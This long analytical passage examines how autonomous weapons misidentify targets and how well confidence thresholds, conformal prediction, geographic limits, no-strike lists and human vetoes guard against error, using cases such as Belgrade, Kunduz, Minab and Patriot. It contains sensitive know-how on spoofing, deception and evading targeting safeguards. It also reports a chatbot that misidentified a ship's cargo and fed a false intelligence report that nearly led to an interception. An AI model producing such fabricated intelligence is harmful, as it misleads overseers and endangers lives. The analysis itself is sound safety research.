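The combine harvester belongs to a class that was not in the model's training data. The model has no correct label for it, so any label it assigns is wrong, and the confidence threshold is useful only if such objects score below it.

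Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested this with radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They trained a classifier on two of these types, then showed it all three and compared several ways of spotting ships of the third type.

One method used the ordinary softmax score. Another used the features instead. The researchers averaged the features of all the training images of each known type to get a typical point, then measured how far a new ship lay from the nearest such point. The table gives the chance, in percent, that each method rates a random unfamiliar ship as more doubtful than a random familiar one. Random guessing would score 50.

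| Dataset | Type left out | Softmax score | Distance from known types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 63 | 60 |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42 | 66 |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 43 | 88 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 46 | 58 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75 | 83 |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58 | 48 |

In three of the six cases the softmax score did worse than chance, meaning that the classifier tended to give higher confidence to ships of a type it was not trained on than to ships of types it was. Raising τ in those cases would remove familiar ships faster than unfamiliar ones. Distance did better in four cases, sometimes by a lot, but failed on tankers in the second dataset. All of these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would perform in practice, because each is the best result from six models and a designer would not know beforehand which model to pick.

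Distance was also often nearly useless for spotting ordinary mistakes, in which the classifier confuses two types it was trained on. A weapon would probably need both measures, one to catch unfamiliar objects and one to catch these mistakes.

Shaya found that a network can fail on a vehicle type it was trained on when it sees that type from a new angle, even if it has seen other types from that angle. He trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and ten more types at only one, then tested it at the angle those ten lacked. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, it identified the ten correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training pictures at the test angle. It mistook the vehicle for one of the other 30 types in 90% of their pictures. It was right 69% of the time on those 30, so a tester who looked mainly at them would think it worked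 fairly well at that angle.

Shaya calls these misidentifications "confident", but he counted labels and did not report the scores, so a confidence threshold might have caught some of them. He also suggests a better rule, which compares the angle from which the aircraft took a picture with the angles in the training data for each vehicle type. If the gap to the nearest training angle is large for any type the object might be, the system should refer the picture to an analyst. This rule doesn't use the label or the confidence score, so it still works when both are wrong, but it depends on an accurate record of the training data.

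### Labels that stand in for military status

A model can be well calibrated to its training labels and still give civilians high scores as combatants. The people who label training pictures rely on visible signs of a combatant, such as a uniform, a rifle or a place in a convoy, and the model learns to predict their labels. A score of 0.97 therefore means that people labelling similar pictures would very probably have written "combatant". Whether the person is legally a combatant depends on facts that may not be in the picture. A civilian may, for example, be wearing his brother's army jacket to keep warm.

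Calibration tests can't reveal this kind of error, because testers check the model's answers against the same sort of labels. If the labellers counted every armed man in a village as a fighter, a model that does the same will look accurate and calibrated.

The link between visible signs and combatant status can also change during a war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the examples of new military uniforms and changed legal definitions. An army that runs out of uniforms may fight in civilian clothes, and civilians may buy surplus camouflage. The labels can then become less accurate even if the images are just as sharp. The paper is a short survey with no measurements, and some of its other warnings, such as weapons that resist being switched off, are much more speculative than its point about uniforms, which is hard to dispute.

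The radar and infrared experiments don't test any of this, since their labels are vehicle types or just "vehicle" and "person".

### Deception

An enemy can also cause misidentification on purpose, by changing how objects look to the sensor or by tampering with the model's training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes both methods and notes that small physical changes to an object can greatly change how a model labels it. For example, researchers have made an image recogniser confidently misread a road sign. Deception can hide a real target or make a protected object look like one, perhaps to discredit the side that attacks it.

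Deliberate deception weakens the threshold more than accidents do. In the earlier table, only 3 of 9,500 harmless objects scored 0.95 or more, but nobody had tampered with those objects. An enemy who knows that a weapon has a threshold will look for the rare cases that pass it and produce more of them. Tests on ordinary objects can't establish an upper limit on how often this will succeed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes that people must stay involved because they can recognise tricks that software misses. This is reasonable for a doctored road sign, which most drivers would still read correctly, but less convincing for decoys, which armies have long built to fool people. It also assumes that the operator sees the object itself, whereas the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado were looking at a symbol.

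### Conformal prediction and abstention

A model that outputs a single label with a score has to choose one class even when two are almost equally likely. Conformal prediction turns the output into a set of possible classes, with a stated chance that the set includes the right one. A rule can then make the weapon hold fire if the set contains more than one class.

The commonest version works as follows, with invented numbers and a target of 90%.

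1. Engineers set aside 99 labelled pictures that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, they subtract the share the model gave to the correct class from 1. A large result means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 plus 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new object, the set includes every class whose result would be 0.85 or less, which means every class with a share of at least 0.15.

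If the shares for a new object are 0.70 for "rocket launcher", 0.25 for "lorry" and 0.05 for "bus", the set contains "rocket launcher" and "lorry", so the weapon abstains. If the shares are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the set contains only "rocket launcher", so the rule allows the attack.

The method is attractive because its promise of 90%, known as coverage, is proven for any model, however badly calibrated. But the proof requires the new object to come from the same population as the set-aside pictures, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of this condition as "all too common". A weapon calibrated on soil and used in a city would violate it. The method also can't help with the combine harvester, because no set drawn from the model's list could include the right class.

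Coverage is also an average over all objects, not a guarantee for each one. As *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, a system can reach 90% by covering every familiar case and failing on all the unfamiliar ones. If 900 of 1,000 vehicles are army lorries and 100 are ambulances, a weapon could identify every lorry correctly, misidentify every ambulance, and still reach 90% coverage.

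The abstention rule makes this worse. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain several classes, including the right one, and the other 400 contain a single class, which is wrong in 100 cases. Coverage is the promised 90%, but the weapon fires only on single-class sets, and a quarter of those are wrong. Anyone who approves such a weapon should ask for the error rate among the sets on which it would fire.

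Combining two models doesn't necessarily strengthen the coverage guarantee. Suppose each model produces sets with 95% coverage, and the weapon keeps only the classes that appear in both. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) proves only that the combined sets have at least 90% coverage, since either model could have dropped the right class. The combined sets are also smaller, so the weapon would abstain less.

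Researchers are developing versions of conformal prediction that cope with changing inputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system, built for a different kind of classifier, that raises an alarm when its inputs change and then gives more weight to the calibration cases most like the new inputs. According to the paper, the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to the system as built. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) reduced the loss of coverage on altered versions of standard test images, such as handwritten digits, but their prediction sets grew larger. A weapon with larger prediction sets would hold fire more often in unfamiliar places.

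### Evidence from Ukraine

According to a podcast interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Pentagon's Maven software for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery was trained on pictures taken during the war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US staff tried to use Maven to monitor the movement of refugees and found that it was not much use. It first needed satellite images of Ukraine in its training data.

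The failure and the remedy in this account both fit the experiments well. However, the account is second-hand and includes no accuracy figures, and Maven flags objects for analysts but does not fire weapons.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports from Kyiv that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar hazard of semi-autonomous warfare in an American strike on a school in Iran. But none of this provides a reliable figure for how often drones with trained target recognition pick the wrong object in Ukraine.

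Such a figure would be hard to produce, because someone would have to record everything the software labelled a target and then establish what each object was. An attack drone usually destroys itself along with its camera, and what it hit is often behind enemy lines. A count of hits would not be enough, because it would include accurate strikes on misidentified targets.

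## Geographic limits and lists of protected places

A confidence score comes from the same classifier as the label, so both can be wrong about the same object. A weapon normally calculates an object's position separately, from navigation and range measurements. A rule about position can therefore block an attack on a mislabelled object even if the label's confidence score is 0.99.

### Permitted areas and time limits

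Before a mission, staff draw the permitted area on a map as a polygon and load the coordinates of its corners onto the weapon. They can also add start and end times.

1. The weapon gets its own position from satellite navigation or motion sensors.
2. It adds the measured direction and distance to the target, which gives the target's position.
3. It tests whether that point lies inside the polygon. One standard method draws a straight line outwards from the point and counts how often the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means that the point is inside.
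4. It compares its clock with the permitted times.
5. If the position or the time is wrong, it holds fire.

A geographic check has to use the target's position as well as the weapon's, because a weapon near the boundary could otherwise fire at something on the other side.

Suppose the classifier labels a city bus as a rocket launcher. The geographic limit blocks an attack while the bus is outside the permitted area but allows one if the bus drives into it, although the label is still wrong.

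The number of errors a boundary prevents depends on where civilians are relative to the enemy. In the first hypothetical example, the weapon encountered 1,000 objects, 50 of them hostile, and fired at 45 hostile and 19 non-hostile objects. Suppose its operators now draw a smaller area that contains 40 of the 50 hostile objects.

| Permitted area | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
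| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No boundary | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| Contains a fifth of the non-hostile objects | 36 | 3.8 | 10% |
| Contains half of them | 36 | 9.5 | 21% |
| Contains four-fifths of them | 36 | 15.2 | 30% |

In open desert, a geographic limit might prevent most mistaken attacks. In a town where the enemy and residents use the same streets, a smaller area reduces both correct and mistaken attacks, and the share that are mistaken hardly changes.

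Time limits work similarly. A shorter search means fewer encounters and leaves less time for the information the operators had at launch to go out of date. A limit can also exclude hours when civilians are likely to be around, such as market mornings. Like the boundary, it does not protect a civilian who is in the area while the weapon is searching.

### How a no-strike list works

A no-strike list marks places inside the permitted area that the weapon must not attack. The US Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes how the American military compiled its lists at that time. Intelligence agencies, military units, allies and other government departments nominated places. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervised the approval of nominations, and the commander responsible for the region approved the list.

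Each entry has an identification number, a name, coordinates and a code for the place's use. The code for a hospital is 43410, for example, and the code for an embassy is 77810. The most sensitive categories also include schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams, while housing, markets and most power stations are in a less sensitive group. Staff are supposed to record each building's corners as well as its centre. The Joint Staff warns that coordinates taken from some coarser imagery are not accurate enough for the software that estimates damage to nearby buildings.

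Staff must check each target against the latest list before an attack. If the target is on the list, normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can remove it. Exceptions apply to urgent strikes on places that intelligence confirms are in military use, and to troops under fire from a listed place. If a listed building is near the target, staff estimate the likely harm and may change the weapon or the aim point, but they can still approve the attack.

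The list is therefore not quite a hard constraint for human planners. An autonomous weapon would probably need a simpler rule, such as holding fire whenever the expected blast reaches a listed building. The ethical governor's rules for cemeteries and hospitals are roughly like this.

The rules for keeping the list current have a gap. Imagery used to estimate damage should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a commander's waiver, but according to a footnote, this does not set a standard for refreshing the database. The instruction does require "frequent and routine reviews" of the list. It also lets commanders add a place before anyone has verified it, which seems right because leaving out a real clinic is usually worse than protecting an empty warehouse for a week.

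People chose or approved the targets in the three American strikes described next, so these cases provide evidence about lists and target files, not autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon with a no-strike list would depend on the same kind of data.

### Belgrade, 1999: the embassy's old address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The bombs hit the point they were aimed at, but the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away.

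According to the US government's explanation to China, published in the State Department's *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, intelligence officers knew that the agency was at Bulevar Umetnosti 2 but needed its coordinates. One officer took the street numbers of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and assumed that the buildings there followed the same numbering. The buildings were numbered differently, and the method led to the embassy.

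The no-strike list should have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Defense Secretary William Cohen said that every embassy in the city was on the list, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. But the databases still had the Chinese embassy at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away according to CIA Director George Tenet's testimony, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). When staff checked the target's coordinates for protected places nearby, they found none.

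Both accounts conclude that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. This is plausible because staff did run the check and the bombs were heading for the embassy's true position. A list of protected places can therefore catch a misidentified building even when everyone involved believes the identification is correct.

Checking more databases didn't help, because several of them contained the same old address. The State Department said that the target and no-strike databases "were not independently constructed", so the error had spread from one to another. In reliability terms, this was a common-cause failure. Reviewers at the US European Command also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what a mapping analyst had entered in the database, a process Tenet called "circular".

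The embassy's new address was easy to find. It was in the phone book, and American officials had visited the building. A 1997 intelligence report also had the right address, but nobody entered it in the database. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike, though he never suspected that it was an embassy. He tried again on the night of the attack, but the bomber was already on its way.

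Tenet said the databases were neglected because intelligence staff built them "to catalog targets not non-targets", and that keeping them current for cities around the world was impossible. After the bombing, US agencies agreed to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened and, in future conflicts, to ask other governments where their buildings were. HuffPost's *Dealing with a PR Disaster* notes that China accused the United States of attacking deliberately, despite President Clinton's apologies.

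### Kunduz, 2015: a list that was not on the aircraft

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military counted at least 30 dead, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the figure at 42, including 14 of its staff. According to Spokane Public Radio (2015), the Pentagon said the attack lasted 29 minutes and MSF said it lasted more than an hour.

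This time the hospital was on the no-strike list, as General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, confirmed (The Intercept, 2016). But the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to support troops on the ground, and nobody had loaded the list onto its systems. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that one of the gunship's main communications systems failed on the way to Kunduz, so the crew could no longer receive updates from several headquarters.

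The Washington Times (2016) reports another reason besides the early take-off. Planners had left the list out of the operation's plan, which was on the aircraft's computers. An operations officer remembered seeing a piece of paper with the hospital's coordinates at least two days before the attack. The official investigation concluded that the list "was available but not considered".

The investigation, summarised by CENTCOM (2016), found that the crew and the ground commander both believed the gunship was firing at an insurgent-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. It attributed the attack to human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and identified 16 service members for possible discipline. Hospital staff began calling US officials at about 2:19 a.m., but the ground commander did not halt the attack until about 2:38, according to a separate CENTCOM memo.

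A loaded no-strike list might have prevented the attack, but only if the crew had looked up the building their guns were pointing at. The insurgents' building was not on the list, so looking it up would not have warned them. Software could automatically compare the guns' aim point with the list for every shot, and this seems to be the strongest case for building such a list into a weapon.

The military verified the coordinates of MSF's and similar facilities in Afghanistan and began loading the list onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages received in flight. This fixes the problem of the missing list, but the loaded copy can still be out of date by the time of an attack.

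### Minab, 2026: a school on file as a military building

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Livingstone. Other Iranian figures are higher.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building had once been part of that base. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016 (The New York Times, 2026). The school had its own public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents its colourful website and years of online presence.

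People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the Times that the DIA's target file still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command used this outdated information to create the strike's coordinates. Staff are supposed to check old DIA data against newer imagery, but investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error.

Later reports describe missed warnings. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen because computer systems did not share it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting software had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for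 "expediency". Both reports could be true, since a warning about the age of a file would not necessarily mention a school.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October, when Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the November elections. Most of what the public knew about the inquiry by then therefore came from anonymous sources, and parts of it may turn out to be wrong.

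If the accounts are right, a database entry that wrongly labeled the school as military may have both made it a target and kept it off the no-strike list. Under the 2015 instruction, staff start a list by searching the database for the codes of protected places, such as schools. If staff still did this in 2026, the search would have missed a school whose only code was military.

A rule about the age of the file might have worked better. Software could block any strike based on an entry that nobody has checked against recent imagery, without needing to identify the building. CNN's sources describe a similar check, but it produced a warning that staff could ignore. A hard constraint would also have delayed strikes on real targets with old files, which may be why officials in a hurry bypassed the warnings on the first day of a war.

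News outlets have widely reported that the US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in. Reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Times reported that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

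These accounts do not establish that AI picked the school, or that the speed of AI targeting led people to skip the checks. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. That was an early view from inside the government under investigation, so it does not settle the matter. The reported mistake in the target file could have happened without AI, since the building had been part of the base and the file was years old.

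### Navigation errors and jamming

A rule about position also needs to know where the weapon and its target are. Suppose satellite navigation gives the weapon's position to within 10 metres, and its camera's pointing angle is off by half a degree. At a range of two kilometres, the camera error moves the target's calculated position by about 17 metres. The total error could be 27 metres, so designers could add a 30-metre margin around every protected place and inside the edge of the permitted area. (All these figures are invented.)

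Jamming can make the position error far larger. If an enemy drowns out the satellite signal, the weapon has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, whose errors build up over time. If the estimate drifts by a kilometre an hour, after 18 minutes it will be off by 300 metres, the distance between the Yugoslav arms agency and the Chinese embassy. A well-designed weapon can detect that it has lost the signal and hold fire once the possible error exceeds the margin.

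Spoofing, in which the enemy broadcasts false signals, is harder to deal with because the receiver calculates a wrong position that may look normal. Comparing that position with the motion sensors can reveal a sudden jump, but a slow, steady shift is harder to spot. The permitted area and the no-strike list would then fail together, because both use the same false position. If the calculated position is three kilometres too far east, the bus outside the permitted area may appear to be inside it, while the listed hospital appears three kilometres from its true location.

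### People who move

A no-strike list consists mainly of buildings and other fixed places. The Joint Staff's rules for automatic list generation cover places with geographic coordinates, and staff may have to enter individuals by hand. Moving people and vehicles usually have no entry. Refugee camps are a protected category, but people who stopped in a field last night are not on the list until someone reports them.

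Human planners can partly make up for this by looking at the area around a target. The instruction calls estimates of civilian harm "perishable" and tells planners to count any tents they see nearby. An autonomous weapon could also search its camera images for tents, but it would then be relying on a classifier again.

Rules based on position can follow moving objects if something reports where they are. The C-RAM's protective sectors move with friendly aircraft because the system tracks them. Aid organisations can give armies the coordinates of a hospital, as MSF did in Kunduz, but nobody can report the position of every civilian who might walk down a road.

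## The human operator's power to stop an attack

An operator watching a road through a camera might see a civilian whom geographic limits and no-strike lists don't protect, and call off the attack. Operators can also act on things no designer wrote a rule about, such as a coffin in the middle of a group that the software has labelled a patrol. But an operator who sees only the label has little more information than a rule based on the label alone would use.

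### Approval, supervision and launch without contact

Patriot offers two of the main arrangements for human control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, so no attack happens if the operator is confused or looking elsewhere. In automatic mode, the same confusion or inattention allows an attack to go ahead. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

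Some weapons have no contact with their operators after launch. Operators make their only decision before the weapon has found anything, so they choose an area and a target profile rather than a particular object.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | How long they have | Is the information independent of the classifier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before each attack | A proposed target, shown as a symbol, a picture or a file | Seconds for an incoming missile, possibly hours for a building | Yes, if it comes from another sensor or another unit. No, if it is only the label |
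| Supervision with a power to abort | The weapon's tracks and the attacks it is planning or carrying out | Until impact, which in air defence may be under a minute | The same, but with less time to consult another source |
| No contact after launch | Maps, intelligence and the target profile | As long as they like before launch, and no time afterwards | Yes, but it does not describe the object the weapon will find |

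An operator's judgement can be more or less independent of the model's. A person who looks at the same camera picture as the model may recognise a bus that the model has misclassified as a launcher, but cloud or distance can cause both to misidentify a target. A Patriot operator can check the symbol on the screen against the track's speed and altitude, which come from the radar and not from the classifier, but this takes time and some idea of what to look for.

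Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few chances to intervene. Hawley says a contractor's engineer told him that the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of hitting the wrong object. Patriot works lower in the atmosphere, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its guidance because of the mode's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

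### What the Army taught its Patriot crews

Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's project on the Patriot shootdowns, wanted to know how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's boards had already reviewed the operators' actions minute by minute. Hawley's team used a method from accident research that traces mistakes back to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

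Hawley calls the first link in the chain "undisciplined automation". Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Over 25 years, the crew's job changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, but training and procedures did not keep up.

Training reinforced the air defence branch's culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised air battles much as they practised packing up and moving the battery, by repeating a routine until they could do it well, and evaluators tested them on that routine. A crew could pass every test and believe it was ready for combat without ever having to decide whether the software was wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key battery and battalion posts. Its board of inquiry concluded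 that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The result was automation bias, which Hawley defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. He warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do.

His team recommended redesigning the operator's role so that soldiers, not the software, actually decide whether to fire, and building more expertise in crews and command teams. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, and it called for training on confusing scenarios that include surprises.

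This case study covered two accidents and had no comparison group of crews who had caught a misclassification, so it can't show how much each cause mattered. But the explanation partly predates the accidents. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence, and he recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

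By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Instructors taught trainees to query the system about its classifications, and training included incidents like those of 2003. But training had not become much longer, and Hawley had grown more pessimistic. He now doubted that anyone knew what training would be adequate for this job, because people are poor at staying alert for long periods and then judging a situation quickly. In his view, even if "a warm body at the system's control station" meets the official requirement for human control, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

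After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force imposed a stronger veto, barring Patriot units from firing even in self-defence without specific permission from Air Force controllers. The controllers had a wider view of the airspace, so they could judge a target on more than the symbol the battery saw. No more missiles came after the order, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of combat.

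### An experiment on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice from a machine, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested the tendency to act on bad advice with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

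Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They had a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had only 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some features were partly or fully hidden.

In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

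The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the civilians in 11.6%. The rates in the paper's summary tables are higher, at 14% and 23%, but the cadets still switched much less often. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a person made little difference to them. The civilians hardly responded to either description.

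The AI's advice was sometimes right, so Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to wrong advice in the easier rounds, where they could check the answer against the picture. Civilians did this in 9% of 1,592 trials. That total seems to include trials in which the AI was right (702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them, gives about 1,580). If so, civilians followed more than 9% of the wrong advice they received.

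Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason. The cadets knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. Guessing would give 50%, so many of the civilians had good reason to take advice, and some of the difference may reflect skill rather than resistance to bias.

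The experiment is encouraging about people who can see the target themselves. It is less informative about a Patriot operator, who sees a symbol that the classifier chose. The harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, most closely resemble the operator's situation, but the researchers left them out of this analysis because participants could not check the advice.

More accurate classifiers may also worsen automation bias, because operators get less practice at catching errors when the system rarely makes them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

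### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and military aircraft used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the data the ship's Aegis system recorded with what the crew reported.

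| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code that they linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Higher, and increasing |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airport and had not changed its range setting as the airliner flew on. The crew could see the altitude only as a number on a small display. To see that the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare two readings during a gun battle, after colleagues had called out that it was an F-14.

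Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. They treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust one's own judgement over a machine's even when the machine is more reliable. Their account seems to slightly overstate what Aegis did, since it measured the flight correctly but left the crew to work out what the aircraft was. The crew also seem to have misread or overlooked the data rather than distrusted them.

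The crew misjudged the aircraft even though the Aegis data were correct. A fixed rule against firing at a climbing aircraft that transmits a civilian code would have blocked the launch, if it had taken its readings directly from Aegis and not from the crew. But an attacker who knew about the rule could exploit it by climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

### The shrinking role of air defence operators

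At least 89 militaries use air defence systems. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems from around the world. They also studied in detail how people and machines worked together in four sets of failures: the Vincennes shootdown, the Patriot shootdowns, the shootdown of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, and the shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner in Iran in 2020.

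Bode and Watts found that as designers handed more tasks to machines, operators moved "from active control to passive supervision". They call the remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator has little to do most of the time, but then has to judge within seconds whether a process the machine carried out has gone wrong. Bode and Watts think each small step toward automation made the next seem normal, so militaries came to accept a reduced human role without ever openly deciding on it.

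Bode and Watts argue that to control a particular attack meaningfully, an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. They had not learned about the classification errors, their communications equipment had not arrived, and the Army had taught them to fire early. Bode and Watts also want operators to be able to abort an attack, but a crew that doesn't meet the other conditions has no good basis for deciding when to do so. They consider strict training necessary but not sufficient.

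Because the study chose cases that had failed, it can't show how often supervisors succeed. The Vincennes case also fits the study's main finding poorly. The crew was busy and chose to fire, so the problem was overload and bad information rather than passive supervision.

### A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the claim was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). No autonomous weapon was involved, but the case shows how an error by software can reach the people who are supposed to check it.

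An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's report, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

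The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military called off the operation, and one source said the episode "almost started a war".

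People therefore both spread the error and caught it. The analyst passed on the chatbot's answer in a familiar format, so later readers had no reason to suspect its source. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the underlying intelligence, which they could check independently of the chatbot's conclusion. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN did not explain exactly how the officials found the mistake, so it is hard to say whether a routine check worked or someone happened to be curious. CNN's story also relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

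The analyst's behaviour is consistent with research on chatbot users. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that users spent less and less time checking results. Users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

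### How many mistakes a human veto can catch

People who consider a human veto a necessary safeguard often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an early warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov decided that the alarm was false, partly because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than a handful of missiles. The system had no rule covering this, but a person with a general understanding of nuclear war could work it out. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship are a more recent example.

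Critics reply that most operators are not in Petrov's position. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Speed and staff numbers are both part of the reason. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System used 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the corps had more than 100 times as many to check.

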